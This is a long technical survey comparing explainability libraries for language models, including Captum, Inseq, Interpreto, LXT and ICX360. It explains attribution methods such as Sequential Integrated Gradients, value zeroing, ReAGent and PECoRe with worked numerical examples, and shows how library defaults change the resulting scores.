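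Captum can now attribute text to parts of an image. In an example from its documentation, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, describes a photograph of a light teal Volkswagen Beetle in front of a yellow wall with two brown doors. The user divides the picture into a grid of 20 rectangles, or has another model, SAM-2, outline the objects in it, which gives 14 segments. Captum then paints over one rectangle or segment at a time and measures how the probability of the description changes. The user can get a heatmap for the whole description or only for "Volkswagen Beetle".

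With 14 segments and a reply of 21 tokens, ablation takes 15 model calls in single-pass mode, or 315 steps if the model works token by token. Ablation replaces segments with patches of plain colour, which are as unnatural in a photograph as placeholders are in a sentence, so the concern that led Miglani and colleagues to recommend realistic baselines for text also applies to these heatmaps.

Captum is harder to use with commercial models that users can reach only over the internet. Its language-model interface calls the model directly and reads its logits, and Captum's reference lists no class for remote models. Perturbation methods need only a model's outputs, so in principle they should still work. A user could write a function that sends each altered prompt to the service and returns a number, then pass this function to Captum's general ablation method. But the service would have to report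 the probability of a text the user chooses, and the user would have to handle the templates and targets, which the new interface was meant to do for them.

Encoder-decoder models such as T5 don't appear to fit the interface either. Captum's reference pages don't mention them, but its source code appends each target token to the prompt before predicting the next one, which is how a decoder-only model processes text. In an English-to-French translation model, this would add the French output to the English source, and the encoder would process it as more text to translate.

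## Inseq in 2024: new methods and the tracing of context

Inseq's two releases in 2024, versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, together added three attribution methods, a command that finds which generated words depend on a given piece of context, and support for much larger models. The three methods are designed to measure what a word contributes while disturbing the rest of the model's computation as little as possible.

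### Integrated Gradients, one word at a time

Integrated Gradients moves every word from its baseline to its real embedding at the same time, so halfway along the path, the model processes a sentence in which every embedding is midway between a baseline and a real word. Sanyal and Ren tried to fix this in Discretized Integrated Gradients by keeping each point close to a real word. But Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that those words can form a sentence with a different meaning from the original.

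Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Inseq added in version 0.5.0, changes one word at a time. To score word i, it replaces only that word with a placeholder, then moves it back to its real embedding in small steps while all the other words keep their real values:

score of dimension j of word i = (xᵢⱼ − bⱼ) · mean of ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ along this line

Here F is the attributed function and b is the embedding of the placeholder. The method repeats this for every word, adds up the values across each word's embedding dimensions and scales the results. Enguehard recommends the mask token as the placeholder, because models such as BERT learn to treat it as a gap that any word could fill. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Enguehard suggests using the padding token, which normally fills out short inputs.

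Enguehard tested the method on three BERT-type classifiers and three datasets of film reviews, the same set-up as Sanyal and Ren. The method had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. With the mask token as the baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients beat the discretized version in all nine, which reverses Sanyal and Ren's ranking. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than whether the path passed near real words.

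Because the method varies only one word at a time, that word's dimension scores add up to F(original sentence) − F(sentence with that word replaced), which is the score ablation gives with the same placeholder. In the earlier example with two features, A and B would therefore get their ablation scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Enguehard's comparison did not include ablation, so it can't show whether the gradients add anything beyond masking each word in turn. Inseq's default heatmap differs from ablation because it uses the length of each word's vector of scores instead of the sum.

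The method is also slow, since it repeats Integrated Gradients for every word. For sentences of about 25 words, using 10 points per word takes as much computation as using 250 points for the whole sentence. With computation matched in this way, comprehensiveness for BERT was 0.373 with the sequential method and 0.352 with ordinary Integrated Gradients. Scoring 2,000 longer reviews took about five days on one graphics processor. In a text generator, attributing one generated token to 100 input tokens, with 10 points for each, takes 1,000 gradient computations. Enguehard suggested that the method could work on models like GPT-2 but tested only classifiers.

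### Value zeroing

Version 0.6.0 added value zeroing, which measures how much one token's representation inside the model depends on another's. Researchers often use attention weights for this, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) objects that attention is only one part of a layer, and the parts after it can change how much each token matters. Deleting a word from the input doesn't isolate that word's effect either, because the deletion also changes the attention weights among the remaining words.

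To avoid both problems, value zeroing sets one token's value (the vector it passes to other tokens) to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The model then computes the rest of the layer as usual, and the score is the cosine distance between another token's new representation and its original one. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

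Suppose a token starts with the vector (1, 0) and attends to a comma and to the word "pictures". To keep the sums short, this example includes only two parts of the layer, attention, which sums the weighted values, and the step that adds the original vector back. The full output is (1.07, 0.6).

| | Attention weight | Value | Output with this value zeroed | Value zeroing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
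| Comma | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (1.00, 0.60) | 0.0004 |
| "pictures" | 0.3 | (0, 2) | (1.07, 0) | 0.13 |

The comma gets most of the attention, but removing its value barely changes the output. Removing the value of "pictures" noticeably changes the output's direction.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on 2,138 sentences in which one word determines the form of the verb. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". They hid the verb and checked which words scored highest for the gap. In BERT, raw attention weights were worse than random numbers at identifying the deciding word, and value zeroing was better than the other measures of how tokens mix.

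This only makes the scores plausible, so the team also compared them with the fall in the right verb's probability when each word was blanked out. The rank correlation for value zeroing was 0.26 in the standard model and 0.31 in one fine-tuned on the task, compared with −0.10 and −0.07 for attention weights. Value zeroing did best, but a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. The team tested only models that do not generate text, and it had itself criticised this kind of deletion as a guide to what happens inside a layer.

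Inseq users can apply value zeroing to chosen heads and layers. The release notes for Inseq *v0.6.0* include an example that zeroes only the cross-attention of a translation model, which separates the influence of the source from that of the translation so far. Like attention weights, value zeroing has no attributed function.

Value zeroing can analyze the finished text once instead of running separately for each generated token, because a token's representation in a decoder never depends on later tokens. Inseq made the same change for attention weights, and as a side effect users can no longer request step scores, such as each token's probability, in the same call. In version 0.6.0, value zeroing failed on models that use a faster form of attention by default, such as Gemma, unless the user switched to the slower form. Inseq's changelog lists a fix made after that release.

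### ReAGent

Occlusion replaces a word with a placeholder that the model may never have seen in the middle of a sentence. ReAGent (Recursive Attribution Generator) uses ordinary words instead. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, get the replacements from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text. The algorithm explains one generated token, the target, as follows:

1. Give each input token a random starting score.
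2. Choose 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's suggestions.
3. Run the model on the altered text and compute Δ, the fall in the target's probability.
4. Add log[(1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)] to the score of every replaced token and subtract it from the score of every other token.
5. Replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens. If the target is still among the model's top three predictions, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

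Finally, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If a replacement lowers the target's probability by 0.5, the replaced tokens' scores rise by log 3, or about 1.1, and the other tokens' scores fall by the same amount. After the softmax, each replaced token's importance relative to the others is nine times what it was before.

A single round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens mattered, because an irrelevant word gains as much as a crucial one when the algorithm replaces them together. Separating the two takes many random draws. Because the starting scores and the draws are random, Zhao and Shan run the whole procedure three times and average the results. A word that makes the target less likely ends up with a share close to zero, so the result doesn't distinguish it from a word that has no effect.

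Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary. For the medium-sized GPT-2 model, the algorithm then needed 4,041 rounds on average instead of 244, and the other five models showed similar gaps. But the scores were not clearly less faithful. Random words did better than RoBERTa's suggestions for all six models on a version of comprehensiveness adapted to text generation, and results were mixed on a matching version of sufficiency. These figures support using RoBERTa to save time, but give little support to the idea that natural replacements produce more faithful explanations.

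ReAGent needs only the model's output probabilities, so it uses less memory than gradient-based methods and could in principle explain a commercial model whose provider reports those probabilities. But Inseq's version still loads the model through the Transformers library. The method also needs many model calls, since three runs of 244 rounds make 732 rounds for each generated token. Zhao and Shan report that ReAGent was more faithful than seven other methods in most of their tests.

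### PECoRe: finding the words that depend on context

All these methods leave the user to decide which generated words are worth explaining. The choice is obvious in a grammar test, but the attribution matrix for a paragraph-long answer has a hundred columns, most of them of no interest. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), which chooses the columns automatically when the question is how a model used some context, such as earlier sentences or a retrieved document.

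The first stage finds the generated tokens that depend on the context. The model writes its output with the context in place. Forced decoding then makes it score the same output without the context, and a metric compares the two predictions at each token. The best metric in their tests was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(v with context) · log [p(v with context) / p(v without context)], over all tokens v in the vocabulary

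If the context makes no difference to the prediction, the KL divergence is zero. PECoRe selects tokens that score well above the average for their sentence, usually by one or two standard deviations.

The second stage traces each selected token back to the context. An attribution method scores the context tokens, with the contrast between the predictions with and without the context as the attributed function. PECoRe again keeps the scores well above the average. The result is a list of pairs, each with a generated word and a context word that influenced it.

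Sarti and colleagues took gradients of two measures that compare the model's predictions with and without context. One is the KL divergence, and the other is the difference in the token's probability. In theory, subtracting the probability without context doesn't change the gradients for the context words, because that probability doesn't depend on them. The result is the same as using the ordinary probability with context. The KL divergence keeps the contrast because its gradient gives each candidate word a weight that depends on both predictions.

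Version 0.5.0 of Inseq added the KL divergence and other step functions that compare two inputs, and it allowed the two texts in a contrast to differ in length. By default it aligns them from the right, so the words they share still line up when one text has extra context at the start. For translations, the library can instead match words by meaning. In their 2024 paper on the toolkit, Sarti and colleagues compare the Italian masculine "il" with the feminine "la" in a translation about a manager, and the scores suggest that the word "manager" is one reason for the masculine.

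### From "hospital" back to "sick"

Version 0.6.0 packaged PECoRe as the command `inseq attribute-context`. In the release example, Inseq passes GPT-2 the context "George was sick yesterday." and the prompt "His colleagues asked him to come", and the model generates "to the hospital. He said he was fine".

The command runs GPT-2 on this continuation with and without the sentence about George and computes the KL divergence for each generated token. The threshold, one standard deviation above the average, is 0.428. Only "hospital" exceeds it, at 0.548. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in PyTorch, this means the context multiplied the probabilities of likely next words by about 1.7 on average (e^0.548 ≈ 1.73).

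The command then uses saliency to score the context words, with the difference in probability as the attributed function. Here the threshold is 0.460, and only "sick", at 0.516, exceeds it. The output is therefore a single pair, in which "hospital" depends on "sick".

This matches what a reader would expect, but "sick" is only 0.056 above the threshold, so a slightly stricter setting would have left "hospital" without a cue. Because the thresholds rise and fall with the scores, a token could still stand out even if the context had almost no effect on the sentence. The KL divergence measures how much the whole prediction changed, so a high value doesn't guarantee that "hospital" became more likely. A user can check this by replacing "sick" with "happy" and comparing the probability of "hospital".

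Users can choose another metric for the first stage and any of Inseq's attribution methods for the second, but attention weights and value zeroing can't use the contrast.

### Tests on translation

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on English-to-French translation because people had already marked which words depend on context in that language pair. One test set had 250 examples from film subtitles in which the model must translate "it" or "they" with the right gender. Another had 400 constructed examples, some about pronouns and others about words with two meanings. In "Hand me that bow", for instance, "bow" should be translated as "arc" after a sentence about shooting and as "ruban" after one about gift wrapping.

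Most translation models see one sentence at a time, so the team first trained three of them to use up to four preceding sentences. These are the results for the larger of their two OpusMT models:

| | Pronouns in subtitles | Pronouns in constructed examples | Words with two meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word before this training | 16% | 41% | 31% |
| Right word after it | 83% | 68% | 38% |
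| Right only when given the context | 58% | 31% | 10% |

A correct translation is poor evidence that a model used the context, as the last row shows. In a quarter of the subtitle examples, the model produced the right pronoun even without the earlier sentences, for instance because it defaults to the masculine. For words with two meanings, most correct translations did not depend on the context.

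In the first stage, the KL divergence matched the human annotations as well as or better than metrics based only on the probability of the chosen token. The share of gradient scores that fell on the context matched them poorly. A model can therefore draw heavily on its context throughout a sentence without this showing which words the context changed. Some apparent mistakes were gaps in the annotation. For example, PECoRe selected the French "votre", a formal "your", because the earlier sentences had used the formal "vous", but the annotators had only marked words for gender.

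For the second stage, the team compared gradients with attention weights, including those of the single attention head that best matched each dataset's annotations. That head lost the most accuracy when PECoRe, rather than people, selected the starting words. Gradients lost less accuracy, but their results varied a lot between examples. All of these tests measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The team then ran PECoRe on unannotated Wikipedia passages and found unexpected errors. One model translated a rugby score of 26-00 as "26:00", as if it were a time of day, and PECoRe traced this to "10:00" in the previous sentence. Another model used the feminine pronoun "elles" for the French king and Madam Elizabeth, apparently because the previous sentence mentioned a crowd of market women. In a passage about reindeer, a model wrote "renards" (foxes) in one sentence and repeated the mistake in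 the next, though it chose the correct word, "rennes", when it translated the second sentence without the context.

In each of these cases, the context made the translation worse. A researcher who tested only pronouns and ambiguous words would have missed the rugby score. But Sarti and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often PECoRe finds a real error and how often it produces a meaningless pair.

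### Context in chat models

PECoRe also works with decoder-only models. Sarti and colleagues gave Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, an invented history of a church in Groningen "built in 1877" and asked how old the building was. The model wrongly answered 143 years and included the date. PECoRe correctly traced the date in the answer to the date in the text, but attribution can't show whether a model reasoned correctly from a fact it found. PECoRe linked "143" to an instruction to keep answers short, which doesn't explain the faulty subtraction.

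In one example from the 2024 paper, a smaller model, StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B, was given passages retrieved from Wikipedia and asked a question. PECoRe linked the model's reference to its sources to the numbers of the two relevant documents, and its added remark about population to the names of other Hawaiian islands in the passages. It found no link between the passages and the answer itself. This suggested to Sarti and colleagues that the model had memorised the answer, so they asked the question again without the passages, and the model still answered correctly. Qi and colleagues later adapted PECoRe to generate citations for answers produced with retrieved passages.

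### Fitting larger models

In 2023, Inseq's demonstration of 8-bit attribution used a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The 2024 releases offered three ways to work with larger models.

The first is 4-bit compression, added in version 0.5.0, which stores each weight in half a byte. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 28 GB in 32-bit form, 7 GB in 8-bit and 3.5 GB in 4-bit. Gradients need extra memory, but running a model of that size on an ordinary gaming computer becomes feasible. Attribution still takes as many steps as before. Coarser weights also change the model's calculations more, and the 2024 paper includes no figures for how much 4-bit compression alters the scores.

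Version 0.5.0 also works with Petals, a system in which people pool their computers over the internet and each machine runs part of a model. The Inseq tutorial *Attributing Distributed LLMs with Petals* uses it with LLaMA 65B, whose weights alone would take up 260 GB in 32-bit form. The prompt describes two journeys, one of 90 minutes and one of 100, and asks which is faster. The model correctly chose the first, but with a probability of about 53%, roughly 8 percentage points more than the second.

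A contrastive attribution with input times gradient, comparing "1" with "2", took about 38 seconds. The word "minutes" generally scored high, while the scores for "hour" were less clear. The tutorial suggests that the attribution may be uninformative because the model had such low confidence in its answer. At 38 seconds per gradient, Integrated Gradients with 50 points would take about half an hour for one token. Inseq also can't access a model's internals through Petals, so attention weights are not available.

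Version 0.6.0 added support for splitting a model across several GPUs, which suits laboratories with their own hardware. According to the release notes, this works with every model and method in the library. A 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form needs 140 GB for its weights, so it fits on two 80 GB GPUs with little room left for gradients.

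## The libraries in 2025 and 2026: coverage and defaults compared

At the end of 2024, Inseq could attribute generated text but not measure faithfulness, and ferret could measure faithfulness only for classifiers. Interpreto, a library that Poché, Mullor and colleagues presented in December 2025, does both. They describe it as a single tool for interpreting classifiers and text generators from Hugging Face. Most of the team works at French research institutes and companies, but it also includes Gabriele Sarti, Inseq's lead author.

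Interpreto has two modules, one that computes attributions and one that looks for concepts, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations that a person can name.

### Interpreto's attribution module

The module offers ten methods. Six are familiar from the older libraries: saliency, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP.

Three others, SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad, deal with gradients that change sharply when the input changes slightly. Each adds random noise to the embeddings several times and computes the gradient for every noisy copy. SmoothGrad then averages the gradients, SquareGrad averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose the gradients from two noisy copies are 2 and 2 for one word, and 2 and −2 for another. SmoothGrad gives the words scores of 2 and 0, SquareGrad gives both a score of 4, and VarGrad gives them scores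 of 0 and 4.

| Method | Gradients 2 and 2 | Gradients 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 0 |
| SquareGrad | 4 | 4 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 4 |

SmoothGrad gives the word with the steady gradient the highest score, while VarGrad gives it zero. VarGrad's heatmap therefore mostly shows where the gradient is unstable.

The tenth method, Sobol, runs the model on many copies of the text with random words masked. It then measures how much of the variation in the output each word accounts for. In its usual form, the score of word i is

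average variance of the output when only word i changes / total variance of the output

In the earlier prompt with two features, A and B, the probability of the next token was 0.1 with neither, 0.1 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. If all four combinations are equally common, the total variance is 0.085. When B is absent, changing A has no effect, so the variance is 0. When B is present, changing A moves the output between 0.2 and 0.8, a variance of 0.09. The average of these two variances is 0.045, so A scores 0.045/0.085, or 0.53. The same calculation gives B 0.74. The scores add up to more than one because, like ablation, the method counts the joint effect of A and B twice. Variance is never negative, so the scores don't show whether a feature made the output more or less likely.

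For generated text, Poché and colleagues advise users to let the model write its answer first and then pass that answer to Interpreto as the target. When the user selects an output token, the library shows one column of the attribution matrix, which contains the scores of the text before that token. In one example with the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, the output is the second half of an invented sentence, "but, for HF language models, it is even better." When the user selects "models", the highest score is on "language". That word appears only in the output, which shows that Interpreto, like Inseq, scores earlier output tokens, whereas Captum's interface scores only the prompt.

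The two faithfulness metrics are insertion and deletion, which track how the model's output changes as the library adds or removes words in order of their scores. They partly fill the gap that Inseq's developers had hoped to close by connecting it with ferret. The team also plans to add comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which ferret uses.

According to Poché and colleagues, an attribution in Interpreto typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations and finishes in seconds. This is little computation by the standards of the original methods. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for Integrated Gradients. Interpreto's *attribution walkthrough* uses 20 altered copies of a seven-word question for LIME, whereas an example in the original LIME paper used 5,000 samples. There are 128 ways to keep or remove each of seven words, so 20 copies cover less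 than a sixth of them. This is enough for a demonstration, but anyone relying on the scores should use more copies and check that the ranking stays the same.

Interpreto's attribution module accepts only classifiers and decoder-only generators, although Poché and colleagues describe the library as supporting encoder-decoders and tested 16 model architectures, including T5 and BART. Someone studying a T5 translation model can use Interpreto to learn concepts from its activations, but needs Inseq to attribute the translation to the source words.

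Developers can add a method by changing one of three stages: altering the input, running the model or computing gradients, and merging the results. Interpreto's API has corresponding settings for which component alters the text, whether to use gradients, and which component aggregates the scores. SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad, for example, need to differ only in how they merge the results. The library always handles the tokenizer, batching and display, so a researcher with a new way of masking words has little else to write.

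### Learning concepts from activations

An attribution score shows that a word mattered but not what the model took from it. If a news classifier relies on "Jordan", the heatmap looks the same whether the model treated the word as a country or a basketball player. Interpreto's concept module tries to describe this intermediate step. It works in four stages:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer, run a dataset through the first part and save the activations.
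2. Learn a set of concepts that can approximately rebuild those activations.
3. Give each concept a label, for example by collecting the words that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common.
4. Estimate how much each concept affects the model's output.

The library offers 15 options for the second stage. One of them, Semi-NMF, writes each activation vector a as a weighted sum of concept vectors v:

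a ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₂₀v₂₀, with no c below zero

Here the user asked for 20 concepts, and c₁ is the strength of the first concept in this token. The weights can't be negative, so a concept is either present to some degree or absent. Sparse autoencoders, another option, are small neural networks that learn many more concepts but use only a few for each token. They can take hours to train on a large model.

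Other packages already covered parts of this process. NNsight gives access to activations, SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, and Delphi labels the features they learn. Interpreto uses NNsight for the first stage and Overcomplete for much of the second, so its main contribution here is connecting the stages.

Poché and colleagues demonstrate the first three stages on Qwen3-0.6B, using 100 news articles, 20 Semi-NMF concepts and labels from GPT-4.1-nano. The run takes under three minutes on a gaming graphics card. Five of the first ten labels are about names, including "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names" and "Named Entity Indicators". The model may have several patterns for names, the method may have split one pattern into five, or GPT-4.1-nano may have missed the differences between the concepts. They acknowledge that there is no good way to tell a bad label from a bad set of concepts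 or a bad model.

The demonstration leaves out the fourth stage, which the team considers less informative when describing a text generator as a whole. For a news classifier, they compute it from gradients:

importance of concept k = average of |∂F/∂cₖ| over the articles in a class

F is the classifier's output for that class. This method applies saliency to concepts instead of words and has the same limitation: it measures sensitivity, not contribution. The top concept for the "Sports" class, with an importance of 0.112, concerns sporting achievements and event summaries. But one of the top concepts for another class is labeled as concerning factual reporting and event-focused language, which would fit almost any article in the newspaper.

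Concepts can still reveal problems that attributions miss. Poché and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a developer debugging an emotion classifier. The heatmaps highlight sensible words, yet many predictions are wrong. The concepts suggest that the model doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and further checks reveal that two data sources numbered the emotions differently. A heatmap gives little hint of this mistake because the classifier may be reading the right words but have learned the wrong label for them. However, a table of which emotions the classifier confuses might also have led the developer to the bug.

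The two modules do not yet work together. Interpreto can't attribute a concept to the words that activated it, although the team plans to add this.

### What Inseq added in 2026

Sarti and colleagues released Inseq 0.7.0 on 2 February 2026, almost two years after version 0.6.0, and followed it with 0.7.1 on 6 March. Version 0.7.0 is titled "Interactive Visualizations, New Aggregators and more". Inseq now depends on Treescope, a library for exploring arrays interactively in a notebook. Interactive exploration is useful for methods such as value zeroing, which produces a matrix for every layer, so its results may not fit in a single heatmap.

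Inseq has added no attribution methods since version 0.6.0. The project page for version 0.7.1, *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, lists 12 methods: the nine from version 0.4.0 and the three added in versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0. Inseq still has more methods for text generators than Interpreto, but the newest dates from 2024.

Inseq now has 14 step functions, up from 7. It also has a new function for contrastive attribution that subtracts the logits of two candidate tokens instead of their probabilities, so other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect the comparison. The probability function can now also return a log probability.

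Most of what the developers planned in 2023 has not arrived as a built-in method:

| Planned in 2023 | Status in version 0.7.1 |
|---|---|
| Value zeroing | Added in version 0.6.0 |
| Other methods that refine attention weights | Not listed; raw attention weights remain |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Not listed |
| Activation patching | Not listed |
| Tracing outputs to training examples | Not listed |
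| Faithfulness tests through ferret | Not listed |

The table is little evidence of whether these methods are useful. Several are available in other packages, and a small team may reasonably prefer not to maintain another version. But a researcher who wants to compare, say, relevance propagation with Integrated Gradients has to combine two libraries and make sure their settings match.

### Relevance propagation in LXT and text-only access in ICX360

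Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the logit of the chosen token as the starting relevance and passes it back through the network. At each unit, it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to how much each contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. The division continues until all the relevance reaches the input tokens.

Attention makes this harder because it multiplies the attention weight by the value, and both depend on the text. Neither contributes anything without the other, so the LXT package ("LRP eXplains Transformers") assigns half of the relevance to each. Like saliency, the method needs only one forward and one backward pass per output token, so it takes far less compute than Integrated Gradients. It also needs no baseline, unlike DeepLIFT, the most similar method in Inseq.

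LXT's rules have to match the model's internal operations. LXT applies them by replacing parts of the model's code, so a new architecture may need its own patch before LXT can attribute its outputs. The equal split of relevance inside attention is a convention, and a different split could move relevance from one token to another without changing the total.

ICX360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, includes a method called MExGen that can work with text alone. Inseq, Interpreto and Captum's language-model interface all need logits or gradients, which many commercial services don't provide. MExGen removes part of the prompt, has the model write a new response, and measures how similar it is to the original. If the response changes a great deal, the removed part gets a high score.

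MExGen first scores large units, such as sentences, and then scores smaller units within the most important ones. For a document of 20 sentences with 15 words each, removing every word separately would take 300 model calls. Scoring the 20 sentences and then the words in the top three takes 20 + 45 = 65 calls. Like any ablation method, MExGen can miss redundant text. If two sentences repeat the same fact, neither gets a high score, so MExGen doesn't go on to score their words.

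The similarity measure takes the place of the attributed function, and the choice of measure matters just as much. If deleting some text changes "safe" to "not safe" in the response, a measure that mainly compares words would give the deleted text a low score even though the meaning has reversed.

ICX360's two other methods are CELL and Token Highlighter. CELL searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the response in a specified way, such as making it contradict the original response. A user can check the edited prompt by running it. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the words in a prompt that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. It needs access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

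### What the three general libraries cover

For anyone who does have access to the model, Interpreto, Inseq and Captum overlap most. Their current coverage looks like this:

| | Interpreto | Inseq 0.7.1 | Captum 0.9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Yes | No | Yes, outside the language-model interface |
| Decoder-only models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder-decoder models | Concept module only | Yes | Apparently not in the language-model interface |
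| Methods for generated text | 4 perturbation-based, 6 gradient-based | 4 perturbation-based, 7 gradient-based, 1 internals-based | 5 perturbation-based, 3 gradient-based |
| Scores for earlier output tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Units | Tokens, words or sentences | Tokens, which aggregators can merge into words or longer spans | Any text marked in a template, or tokens for gradient-based methods |
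| Faithfulness metrics | Insertion and deletion | None | Infidelity, in the general library |
| Display | Interactive view of one output token at a time | Heatmap of the matrix, with interactive views since 0.7.0 | Heatmaps |

Poché and colleagues' published comparison differs from this one in the entries for units. They give a tick for granularity (the choice between tokens, words and sentences) only to Interpreto, and a cross to Inseq, Captum, ferret and SHAP.

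The cross against Inseq is hard to defend if granularity means being able to score words, because Inseq had tools for merging pieces of words and longer spans in 2023. Captum is arguably more flexible than Interpreto, since its features don't have to be words or sentences. A user can mark a city, a name and its pronoun, or a whole solved example as one feature.

The comparison is defensible if read more narrowly. Interpreto finds word or sentence boundaries once the user sets one option, whereas Captum's templates require the user to mark the features by hand. Inseq normally computes token scores and then merges them, which can give a different result from removing the whole word. Interpreto takes a merging rule only for gradient-based methods, which suggests that its perturbation-based methods alter whole words or sentences at once.

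The comparison also marks Inseq as lacking simple interactive visualisation. This has been less accurate since Inseq 0.7.0, though the full matrix is still harder to read than a single selected column.

### Why the same method can give different scores

Saliency often produces different heatmaps in different libraries because each library has its own default settings. Poché and colleagues warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things. Similar scores from one method can also mean different things if the settings differ.

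Interpreto and Inseq use the name "saliency" for different methods. Interpreto's gradient-based methods multiply the gradient by the input unless the user turns this off, so its "saliency" is what Inseq calls "input times gradient". Inseq's "saliency" is the gradient alone. The multiplication can reverse the ranking, as in Ancona and colleagues' example of two investments.

The libraries also explain different numbers by default. Interpreto uses the logit, Inseq the probability and Captum the log probability. Suppose a model can answer only "yes", with a logit of 5, or "no", with a logit of 3. The probability of "yes" is then 0.88. Removing prompt word A lowers both logits by 2. Removing prompt word B raises the logit of "no" to 5 and leaves "yes" alone. These are the ablation scores for "yes":

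| Attributed function | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.38 |
| Log probability | 0 | 0.57 |

Attribution based on the logit for "yes" assigns all the credit to word A, while attribution based on the probability assigns it all to word B. Word A made both answers more plausible, perhaps by showing that the prompt was a yes-or-no question, and word B made "no" less plausible. Poché and colleagues chose logits because the softmax makes the score for one answer partly reflect the others. That is a good reason when a developer wants to know what supports "yes", but explaining why the model didn't answer "no" requires the probability or a contrast between the two logits.

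For one generated token, probability and log probability rank the input words in the same order under ablation or saliency. The rankings can differ when the user sums the scores over a whole answer. Suppose that removing an input word lowers the probability of one output token from 0.90 to 0.80 and that of another from 0.02 to 0.01. The losses are 0.10 and 0.01 in probability, so the first token dominates the sum, but 0.12 and 0.69 in log probability, so the second does. A summary based on log probabilities can therefore mostly reflect the few output words that the model was least likely to write.

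The libraries also differ in their baselines. Inseq's occlusion replaces a token with the "unknown" token, whereas Captum's template interface deletes the feature if the user gives no replacement. Suppose a model gives "golf" a probability of 0.30 after a sentence about Palm Coast. Replacing the city with a placeholder might lower the probability to 0.05, while Seattle might lower it to 0.10 and Orlando to 0.28. Palm Coast's score, measured as the drop in probability, would then be 0.25, 0.20 or 0.02. The last score is small because Orlando is also in Florida, not because the city is unimportant to the prediction.

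Inseq's default is particularly awkward for GPT-2, whose tokenizer has no separate unknown token and uses the end-of-text marker instead. In training, this marker separated documents, so if occlusion puts it in the middle of a prompt, the model may treat the text before it as irrelevant. The replaced word can then be credited with the effect of all the earlier text. Users can avoid this by choosing another baseline or a method such as ReAGent, which substitutes ordinary words.

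The choice of unit can change the ranking too. If a prompt has one sentence of 20 words scoring 0.02 each and another of two words scoring 0.15 each, adding up the scores puts the long sentence first (0.40 against 0.30), while averaging them puts the short one first (0.15 against 0.02). The sum suits a user deciding which sentence to delete, and the average suits a user looking for the most influential wording.

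Interpreto's documents are inconsistent about the default unit. Poché and colleagues say it is the word, because pieces of words and special tokens are hard to interpret, but it is all tokens according to a comment in the walkthrough. It is therefore safer to set the unit explicitly when comparing results.

### Adding up an embedding

Gradient-based methods have another hidden step, reducing the scores for the dimensions of a token's embedding to a single score. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and token X has the scores (0.6, −0.6) while token Y has (0.3, 0.3).

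| Aggregation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Euclidean length (L2 norm) | √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85 | √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 |

For the same model, text and gradients, Y is the only token that matters if we use the sum, but X matters twice as much as Y if we use the length.

Inseq switched from one rule to the other in version 0.3.3. Earlier versions summed each token's scores and divided the sums by the length of the vector they form, which here gives 0 for X and 1 for Y. Version 0.3.3 instead takes the length of each token's vector and scales the results to add up to one, which gives X 0.67 and Y 0.33. A researcher who upgraded Inseq between two experiments could have found a different most important word with the same model.

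The developers said they switched because Bastings and colleagues had found in 2022 that the length gave faithful results for transformer models, and because positive scores that add up to one are easier to read as shares. The 2022 results came from text classifiers, so they support the choice for text generators only indirectly.

Whether it is better to sum a token's scores or take their length depends on the method. With Integrated Gradients, the sum is the token's contribution to the change in the output, so X contributed nothing and a score of 0.85 is misleading. For saliency, the sum measures what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount. That doesn't correspond to any natural change of word, so the length is the more sensible summary. Captum sums the scores for Integrated Gradients, while Inseq takes the length by default for all its gradient-based methods.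 The two libraries can therefore give different Integrated Gradients scores even if the user has matched the model, baseline, attributed function and number of steps.

Because the length has no sign, a third token with scores of (−0.3, −0.3) would look exactly like Y in an Inseq heatmap, and a user might conclude that both tokens made the model's answer more likely.

Scaling each column to sum to one hides how strong the effects were. If every gradient in the example were a hundred times smaller, X and Y would still get 0.67 and 0.33. A prediction that hardly depended on the prompt can therefore look as though one word decided it. Inseq users can check the unscaled array.

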